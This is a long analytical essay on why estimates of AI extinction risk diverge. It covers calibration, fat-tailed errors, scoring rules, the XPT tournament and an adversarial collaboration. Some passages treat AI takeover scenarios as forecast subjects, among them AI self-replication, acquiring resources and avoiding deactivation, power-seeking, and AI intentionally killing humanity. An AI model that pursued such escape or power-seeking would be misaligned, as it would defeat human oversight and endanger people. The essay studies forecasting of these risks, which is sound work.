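The experiment doesn't show that the true risk is 10%. Each question offered two answers, one of which had to be right, so guessing would have been wrong half the time. By contrast, people who bet a million to one against a given lottery ticket are hardly ever wrong, because nearly all tickets lose. How often an extreme forecast fails depends on the kind of question as well as on the forecaster, and nobody knows what share of questions like "will AI cause extinction?" have the answer yes. The experiment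 gives a reason to distrust the feeling of certainty behind both estimates, but it doesn't provide a replacement for either.

### Error bars and fat tails

Physicists publish a margin of error with each measurement, and better measurements later show whether it was wide enough. If errors follow the normal curve and the margins are right, fewer than 5% of them should exceed two standard deviations, and only about 1 in 1.7 million should exceed five.

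The actual record is worse. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (2002, first published 1986) recall that Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was off by three standard deviations because he relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. They also describe six measurements of a quantity in particle physics that agreed reasonably well until 1973. More accurate measurements since then differ from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and no one has found out why. The six teams had agreed with one another, as had the experts who in 1957 all put the chance of a reactor disaster near one in a million.

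Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared every pair of results for the same quantity. The table gives the share of pairs that differ by more than a given number of standard deviations:

| Measurements | Over 2 | Over 5 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the normal curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically never |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
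| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |

Moderate disagreements are about four times as common as they should be in most of these fields, but disagreements above five standard deviations are tens of thousands of times too common. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. The row for constants covers only seven quantities, and a good part of its tail comes from the gravitational constant, which is notoriously difficult to measure. These problems don't explain the tails in the other rows.

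Some of the errors were plain mistakes, as when one laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 units, give or take 0.82, when the true value was about 31. Others had causes nobody had thought to look for. At a particle accelerator near Geneva, physicists spent years measuring the mass of a particle before they discovered that electric trains were leaking current through the machine and disturbing its magnetic field. This is the same problem as a missing branch in a fault tree, and it occurred in a field where researchers check their work with unusual care. When national laboratories compare basic standards such as length and mass, their results fall far outside the stated uncertainty much less often, so very careful groups can avoid most of these errors.

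Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, proposes a simple explanation for fat tails. Suppose errors follow a normal curve, but scientists misjudge its width by a different amount each time. Usually they are only a little off, but occasionally the true width is three or four times what they reported, and then an error of five reported standard deviations is not unusual. Mixing many such curves gives one whose tails shrink roughly exponentially, far more slowly than a normal curve's.

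The worse people misjudge the width of the error distribution, the more slowly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. Shlyakhter measured this misjudgment with a parameter u, which is zero if people never misjudge the width. It was about 1 for physical measurements and about 3 for two sets of forecasts, the United Nations' 1972 projections of national populations in 1985 and the US government's projections of energy use in 1990. About 2% of errors exceed five standard deviations when u = 1, rising to about 16% when u = 3.

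The forecasts may look worse than they should, because the agencies published high and low variants without saying how likely the truth was to fall between them, and Shlyakhter assumed 68%. But he also left out about a quarter of the energy forecasts, those that missed by more than 100 standard deviations, and including them would have made the record much worse.

These curves can show what fat tails might do to an estimate of AI risk. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI will cause extinction if its abilities pass a certain threshold by a certain date. Someone who assumes normally distributed errors and arrives at 1 in 100 billion must believe that the threshold is 6.7 standard deviations above their best guess. Someone who arrives at 99% must believe that it is 2.3 standard deviations below theirs. If they have misjudged their own uncertainty as Shlyakhter's scientists and forecasters did,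 the probabilities change to:

| Original estimate | With errors as in physics (u = 1) | With errors as in population and energy forecasts (u = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 billion | about 1 in 500 | about 1 in 24 |
| 99% | about 91% | about 79% |

Both estimates move towards the middle. The low one rises by eight to ten orders of magnitude. The high one barely changes when measured in orders of magnitude, although the chance of survival it implies becomes 9 to 21 times larger. Correcting everyone for overconfidence in this way would therefore greatly narrow the spread, almost entirely by raising the lowest estimates.

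The table is only an illustration, because few forecasters reason about a single threshold. Someone who rejects a necessary step in the argument for catastrophe, as Thorstad largely does, has to allow for the chance of being wrong about that step. Their estimate doesn't rely on a margin of safety that a wider curve would erase.

Experts who estimate quantities from their own fields are not much better calibrated. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model, a method in which experts give ranges for the quantities of interest and for test quantities whose true values the analysts know or will soon learn. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate. For the rest, the mismatch between the stated probabilities and the results was too large to attribute to chance.

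According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), those studies involved 320 experts and 3,777 answers to test questions, or about twelve answers per expert. Cooke can use these answers to decide how much weight each expert gets because a dozen are enough to identify an expert whose 90% ranges are badly wrong. But a dozen are too few to test whether an expert can distinguish a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

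### Were the questions unfair?

The psychologists' results depend partly on the questions they chose. Lichtenstein and colleagues themselves give the example of asking whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Many people connect potatoes with Ireland for good reason, and a test with enough questions like this would make anyone look overconfident.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, turned this into a general objection. They argue that people answer such questions using clues, and know fairly well from experience how reliable each clue is. For example, if only one of two German cities has a football team in the top division, that city is probably the larger. For West German cities with over 100,000 inhabitants in the 1988–89 season, this rule was right in 91% of the pairs to which it applied. Someone who uses it and says "91% sure" is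 perfectly calibrated over all such pairs. But a quiz writer who likes surprising answers will pick mostly from the other 9%, and the same person will then look very overconfident.

The theory predicts that overconfidence disappears when researchers draw the questions at random from a familiar class, and two experiments by Gigerenzer and colleagues supported this prediction. The theory also explains why older studies found that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

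This is a serious objection to treating the early percentages as evidence of a fixed human failing. But it can't explain the overconfidence in the physics measurements or the population and energy projections, because nobody chose those quantities to mislead the people estimating them.

It also does little to defend extreme estimates of AI risk. People can trust their clues when they have seen how often those clues work in similar cases. Forecasters of AI extinction have seen no such cases and disagree about which reference class comes closest.

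### Why track records can't settle it

If people differ in how well they are calibrated, an obvious remedy is to find the ones with good records and trust their estimates of AI risk. This runs into arithmetic. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome d, where d is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

(f − d)².

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a probability of 10⁻³, another gives it 10⁻⁹, and nothing happens. Their scores are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁸, so although their forecasts differ by a factor of a million, their scores differ by only about a millionth of a point. Giving a losing election candidate a 41% chance instead of 40% would worsen a forecaster's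 score by 8,100 times as much. Even if the disaster did happen, the two forecasters' scores would differ by only 0.002, because both would be almost as bad as possible.

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more harshly. If the disaster happens, the first forecaster's penalty is 6.9 points and the second's is 20.7. If it doesn't, their penalties differ by only a thousandth of a point per question.

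The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters even for ordinary questions. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had forecast the same 21 world events. One of them ranked third by the Brier score and last by the logarithmic score, after making some extreme forecasts that were wrong. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.15 across all ten people. Both rules reward honesty, so who counts as the better forecaster depends on how heavily one wants to penalize confident mistakes, which is also much of what is in dispute about estimates of extinction.

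Counting events directly is not much easier. By the rule of three, someone would have to give "1 in a million" to three million unrelated events, and see none of them happen, before we could be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than that. The XPT had 172 questions, so this would take more than 17,000 tournaments of the same size, with every question about an event that unlikely.

Exposing a bad forecaster takes far less effort. If events that someone calls one in a million actually happen once in a thousand, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 3,000 such events will happen. If the forecaster is right, that chance is only 0.3%. A large enough set of rare events could therefore identify people whose probabilities are far too low, at least on subjects that resemble those events.

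The events also have to be unrelated. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed that people who don't learn the outcomes as they go can expect to be well calibrated only on events they regard as independent. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of ten AI milestones, and all ten depend on whether progress speeds up. Most likely, nearly all or nearly none of them will happen, so the forecaster will look badly calibrated even if 20% was sensible.

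### What the XPT forecasters got right and wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the XPT's forecasts with events. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Those 38 covered subjects from renewable energy to nuclear weapons, but none concerned extinction.

Overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly at the 3rd percentile.

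Both groups underestimated AI. The institute gives the probabilities they had assigned in 2022 to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

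The experts did better on all four, but the results aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them. If we treat them as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of perhaps two to four. Multiplying the ratios as if the four tests were independent would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of that view.

The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Although the two groups tied overall, their relative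 accuracy varied by subject, and the more worried group was more accurate on AI.

That is a reason to give somewhat more weight to the experts' view of how soon capable AI will arrive. But it has little bearing on whether such AI would try to take power or whether people could stop it, and most of the gap between Thorstad and Kokotajlo came from those steps.

The institute also divided the XPT participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the argument can't yet be settled by siding with the most accurate forecasters. But this is a weak test, because with only 38 questions, many of them related, luck plays a large part in each person's score and would obscure any real connection.

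Two simple rules did better than the typical participant, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. One rule predicted that nothing would change, and the other that existing trends would continue. Applied to extinction, the "no change" rule would give a probability of zero every year, and its forecasts would be correct every year until extinction happened.

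More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, people who gave low estimates of the risk of catastrophe because they expected AGI to arrive late will have to revise them, but those who expect people to keep control of AGI will have no such reason to change theirs.

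## What happens when disagreeing experts argue

Track records can't yet show whose estimates of AI risk deserve more trust, but people who disagree can still try to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice arranged such debates. In the XPT of 2022, superforecasters and experts argued for four months. In spring 2023, the institute recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI and paid them to work out why. Both times, the two sides ended almost as far apart as they began.

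### Four months of argument in the XPT

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that participants' beliefs converged only minimally during the tournament, although the organisers rewarded persuasive explanations. Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners, but less so if they had looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. The temptation to do this is stronger for questions about the distant future, because forecasters are less likely to be embarrassed by a wrong answer.

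Two results fit this account. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. The first result has another possible explanation. Recent data constrain a forecast for next year much more than one for 2100, so someone reasoning honestly from unusual assumptions would also make extreme forecasts only for the long range. The second result is harder to excuse because it is a factual error, which a worried expert who mostly talks to other worried experts could easily make. But misjudging what other people think doesn't mean the expert is wrong about AI.

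The format may have been partly to blame. Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most. McCluskey wanted to concentrate on a few points, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability, but the tournament had 59 questions and the organisers asked each person to cover at least 15. Many superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey showed him the computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causality, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable.

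Alexander suspects that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. If so, a longer discussion of AI alone should have worked better.

### Eight weeks on a single question

The second exercise was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT. They matched the sceptics with 11 people they expected to put the risk above 10%, mostly safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of this second group.

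Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, sceptics and worried participants debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays making the case for concern and questioned specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's position.

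| Estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants, median | 25% | 20% |
| Worried participants, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to 167, which is less than a fifth of an order of magnitude. Part of that small change came from events outside the project. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously since the release of GPT-4 that spring. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one increase that only corrected a typing error.

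### What would change their minds by 2030

The organisers also wanted to know which events by 2030 would bring the two sides closer to agreement. They and the participants collected about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability they would assign to catastrophe if it happened.

Suppose Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether AI will cause that growth, so by 2030 they will agree about the risk. An ideal question would resolve a disagreement in this way, but none of the real questions came close.

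The best of them concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the leading systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a typical pair of opponents, whom they call Blake and Yael:

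| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought the finding 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, which the organisers combine into about 22.2%. The expected gap is therefore

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

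or one point less than before. On the organisers' own logarithmic measure of disagreement, the reduction is about 5%. Nearly all of the expected narrowing comes from Yael worrying less if nothing alarming turns up. If METR did find the abilities, this pair would disagree more than ever.

There is a limit to how much forecasters can expect any such question to change their estimates. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't think they have more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%. A sceptic who expected to be persuaded would have to raise their estimate now.

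Some events that people often argue about would not have changed the median participant's estimate on either side. These included American economic growth averaging 4% a year and a law requiring tests before companies release AI systems.

All these figures depend on people knowing how they would react to events, and there are signs that they don't. The organisers twice asked participants how likely they would consider a catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. When the worried participants had about ten minutes, their median answer was 37%. When they had about an hour, it was 17%, with individual answers ranging from 6% to 90%. That 17% was lower than their estimate for a future without the incidents. They also tended to predict that new policies would hardly change their estimates, but shortly afterwards some of them lowered their estimates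 because of policy.

### A longer period and a wider range of harm

The two sides nearly agreed about the next 1,000 years when the bad outcomes included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. The full results also cover this wider group of outcomes for the period up to 2100, so it is possible to separate the effect of the longer period from that of the extra outcomes:

| AI causes | By | Worried | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
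|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| Death of over 60% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the wider group of bad outcomes | 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the wider group of bad outcomes | 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

Counting more outcomes accounts for about three quarters of the narrowing when the gap is measured in orders of magnitude, and the longer period accounts for the rest. In percentage points, however, counting more outcomes widens the gap, and only the longer period narrows it.

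The two groups nearly agree on the chance of a bad outcome over 1,000 years, but they disagree about every period within that span. The sceptics are more pessimistic about the years after 2100. They gave a 12% chance of a bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 and 20% for the following eight centuries. The worried participants, who expected the matter to be decided much sooner, gave 3% and 1%.

The sceptics put the chance that people misusing AI would cause a large drop in human wellbeing by 2100 at 4%, twice the worried participants' figure, so they were not simply more optimistic about this century either. But the worried participants gave a 12% chance that AI itself would intentionally kill everyone by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02%, which is 600 times lower.

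### Whether the sceptics know the arguments

Unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments, the simplest explanation for all this, can't be the main reason why this group disagreed, because 80 hours of study moved the median sceptic by only 0.02 percentage points. When the organisers asked each side at the end for the best arguments on both sides, the lists also mostly matched. The sceptics could explain why AI systems with all sorts of goals might seek power, and the worried participants could explain why killing every last human is hard. However, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the worried participants' own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Being able to summarise an argument is also only a modest test of understanding it.

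It may matter more among AI researchers who have never looked into the subject. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those invited. Many did not know basic AI safety terms. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that Thorstad disputes. The detailed results are a little less stark, with 21% knowing the idea well or fairly well and 63% having never heard of it or knowing only the name.

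Those who knew the idea better were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, but the correlation here was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The correlation also doesn't show which came first, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The survey results also measure agreement with statements rather than probabilities, and agreement can be hard to interpret. 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

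Field also tested whether information changes minds. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but by too little to rule out chance, and the warnings were not clearly more persuasive than the magazine article. This was a weak test, though, because the reading took only five minutes and only 87 people reached the questions that followed it.

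A live event had a larger effect. In March 2026 about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares present the case of a book he had written with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35, putting objections he had gathered from colleagues, before the audience asked questions of their own. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which the two men wrote together, 89 people gave their estimates both before and after. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the change depended on how much people already knew:

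| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Arguments can evidently move people who haven't heard them before, at least for an hour. Nobody followed up to see whether the effect lasted, there was no comparison group, and some of the audience may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from two people. The more interesting result is that newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the event, but afterwards the newcomers' estimates were higher than the experts'.

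Even the newcomers' shift from 50% to 62% is less than a tenth of an order of magnitude, which is tiny compared with the gaps between experts' estimates.

### Who joins each side, and whom they believe

The Harvard audience was worried before Soares spoke, probably in part because an alarming title attracts worried people. Something similar may happen when people choose a career. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 young AI researchers put the risk above 10%, and that 20 of those 100 go into AI safety, along with 9 of the other 900. More than two thirds of the safety field's experts would then be worried, compared with a tenth of the people they trained with, even if nobody changed their mind after joining.

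Field's figures are consistent with this explanation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.6 on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, against 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. But the survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported it. We would also see these figures if studying the subject made people worried. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to record researchers' estimates before they chose their field and again some years later.

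Selection may affect sceptics too. Expecting little to change is usually a good strategy on short-range questions, so people who naturally expect little change would be more likely to become superforecasters. This could explain why the two groups' medians differ, but it can't explain why their members fail to persuade each other. It also explains little of the spread within each group. At the start of the collaboration, the sceptics' answers covered more than seven orders of magnitude.

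Trust helps explain why persuasion failed. Among the questions for 2030, the most informative for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if the median superforecaster in the XPT put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The median worried participant would lower theirs from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named safety researchers, including Soares, halved their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered that event said it wouldn't affect their own estimates at all. One of them, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Gus, explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

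Rosenberg and colleagues think this is less likely to be blind loyalty than an expectation that peers would change their minds only for good reasons, so that a change would be a sign of important new evidence. Either way, each side takes its signals from different people, so a disagreement can last a long time. But deference can't explain how the disagreement began, because someone in each community had to form a view first. The evidence for deference is also hypothetical, since it rests on what people say they would do in 2030.

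### How fast the world changes, and who has to prove it

The two sides also began with different views of how the world works. Almost everyone in the collaboration expected AI to become very capable. Asked how likely AI was to outperform humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, the median sceptic said 90% and the median worried participant said 88%. But the groups differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among worried participants, and three sceptics answered "never".

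To explain those four extra centuries, sceptics said the last few per cent of tasks might need humans for a long time, robots would lag behind software, and companies might not use powerful AI widely because of its cost or a collective decision to hold back. Their belief in slow change explains well why their estimates were low up to 2100 and much higher over 1,000 years. It can't be the only reason, because the sceptics didn't expect everything to be slow. They gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the worried participants' figure. They also doubted that AI would want to harm anyone, which has nothing to do with speed. Gus put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some fellow sceptics would find this high.

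Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species which has survived for hundreds of thousands of years will die out within decades, while the worried participants thought it was the claim that humans will go on living safely beside something much cleverer than they are. Each side therefore expected the other to make its case step by step, and multiplied the probabilities of those steps to show that the other's conclusion was unlikely, much as Carlsmith and Soares did with their opposite trees.

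Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the worried participants put more trust in long theoretical arguments. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that they have to, because a sceptic can simply point to the historical record, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it will happen. Another reader agreed but thought this was no defence, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when someone has to make them. A third asked whether the worried participants also trust such arguments on other subjects, which nobody has tested. If they trust them only on AI, that looks more like special pleading than a general outlook.

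The burden of proof helps explain why each side felt it was winning, but it explains their probability estimates less well. It determines who wins when the evidence is inconclusive, as in a court, but a forecaster still has to choose between 1% and one in a million.

### Whether both sides can be reasonable

Two people can reason perfectly, share all their evidence and still disagree, if they begin with different priors. Under Bayes' rule, a person who receives new evidence multiplies their old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

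new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The collaboration's starting medians were 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the worried forecasters. If a person at each median agrees that a new finding is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, the sceptic moves to 0.3% and the worried forecaster to 50%. The worried forecaster's odds are still 333 times the sceptic's, and the gap in percentage points has doubled. Evidence that both interpret the same way brings their probabilities together only when it is overwhelming. If the finding were a million times as likely, they would end at 99.9% and 99.9997%, but nothing posted in the XPT was evidence that strong.

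Lasting disagreement therefore doesn't prove that experts are irrational. But in 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two ideal reasoners share a prior and their probabilities are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. XPT participants saw one another's forecasts and still differed, so either their priors differed or they did not give one another's judgement the weight that ideal reasoners would.

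Different priors don't fully justify a disagreement, because someone who learns that equally careful people start from other priors has some reason to doubt their own. Alexander describes struggling with this. He had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, while the tournament's groups gave between 0.3% and 5%. He wants people who deny the moon landings to defer to experts, so it seemed hypocritical not to do the same. But he thought the sceptics' arguments he had seen were bad, and he lowered his estimate only to 20–25%. He joked that he was following the example of the experts and superforecasters, who had refused to defer to each other.

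People with different views of how AI works may disagree about whether a piece of evidence should raise or lower estimates of the risk. The organisers of the collaboration asked participants how their estimates of catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten said their estimates would rise, since such growth would show how powerful AI had become. Eight said theirs would fall, since people would evidently have kept such powerful systems under control, and four saw no effect. Both camps were split on the question, so growth that fast could increase disagreement between some people who are now on the same side.

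## Which elicitation procedures bring experts closer

Months of argument in the XPT and the adversarial collaboration barely moved the forecasters. Researchers in other fields have developed stricter procedures for obtaining probabilities from experts who disagree, and some of these bring estimates closer together. Closer estimates alone are weak evidence that a procedure works, because an organiser could get the same result by telling everyone to write 1%. A procedure that shrinks only the reported spread hides the disagreement. To narrow it, the procedure must bring individual estimates closer together without making the experts less accurate on questions with known answers.

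Nobody can check the accuracy of forecasts about extinction itself, so researchers have to test a procedure on other questions and assume the result carries over. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) similarly proposes that methods that judge forecasters by one another's answers be trusted only where those methods reduce random or systematic error, or help predict events that people can later check.

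### Answering twice

In a Delphi study, experts answer the questions separately and give their reasons. The organisers show everyone the answers and reasons without names, and the experts answer again, often over three rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method for AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They expected it to help experts learn from each other's reasoning and to let those who differed only because they had misread a definition correct their answers.

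The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi with more open discussion. Each expert makes a private estimate, the group compares and discusses the results, and each expert then makes a second private estimate, which the organisers combine with the others' second estimates. In 2018 Victoria Hemming and colleagues reported a trial on 14 future events at the Great Barrier Reef. When the outcomes were known, they found that discussion had cleared up ambiguous wording and improved both individual and group estimates.

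Both procedures work well against misunderstandings and missing information. Comparing reasons, for example, could reveal mismatched assumptions like those about pipes in the ASSURANCE exercise. But the XPT followed much the same steps, and the disagreement remained. Its detailed definitions and shared background material had probably already cleared up most of the confusion these procedures address.

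Neither procedure gives people with different priors much reason to converge, and the second round tempts them to conform. Suppose the panel's median is 1% and one expert discovers her 20% is the highest answer. She may cut it to 5% because an argument convinced her or because she feels uncomfortable standing out, and the second-round figures look the same either way. Anonymity reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it, since she can still see how her estimate compares with the others. Organisers can ask for a written reason for each revision. They can also include questions that will soon have answers, to see whether revising makes people more accurate.

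### Weighting experts by their record

Cooke's Classical Model weights experts by their answers to about a dozen test questions. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives three values that they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true value.

If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below the low value, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the high value. For n test questions, the analysts calculate

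2n × Σ s ln(s/p),

where s is the share of true values that fell in each interval and p is the share that should have. The calibration score is approximately the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck (a chi-squared test with three degrees of freedom). Here are two invented experts who answered ten questions each:

| | Below the low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high value | Calibration score |
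|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The analysts multiply this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and may drop experts with very poor calibration. Unless the information scores differ enormously, A gets hundreds of times as much weight as B.

Weighting experts' estimates can improve the combined estimate, but it doesn't change anyone's mind. If experts A and B differed by a factor of 1,000 before the weighting, they still do afterwards, even if the combined figure comes almost entirely from A's estimate. Readers see the disagreement only if the analysts also publish the individual answers.

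Researchers have disputed whether performance weights beat equal weights, because weights chosen to fit a set of test questions will look good on those questions. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen tried them on questions left out of the weighting and found no reliable advantage. Cooke and others replied with larger tests, which set the weights using some questions and scored them on the rest. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in most studies, though by less than they had on the original questions. The later evidence is better, and it favours performance weights for quantities that resemble the test questions.

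Giving more weight to accurate forecasters is less useful for estimates of AI extinction risk. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), forecasters' accuracy on questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so this weighting would not have clearly favoured either high or low estimates.

### Paying people to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring is for questions that no one can settle in time to reward a good forecast. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate panels, ask each person to predict the other panel's median answer, and pay more for closer predictions. Karger, Monrad and colleagues reasoned in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that people who expect the other panel to work hard and answer well should do the same.

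They tested this in June 2021 with 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities less than four weeks ahead, including oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for bonuses by being close to the true values, and another by being close to the answers of a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, the bonuses went to people drawn at random. The table gives median scores on a scale where lower is better:

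| Who got the bonuses | People | Error in the middle estimate | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those closest to the truth | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Those closest to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| People drawn at random | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

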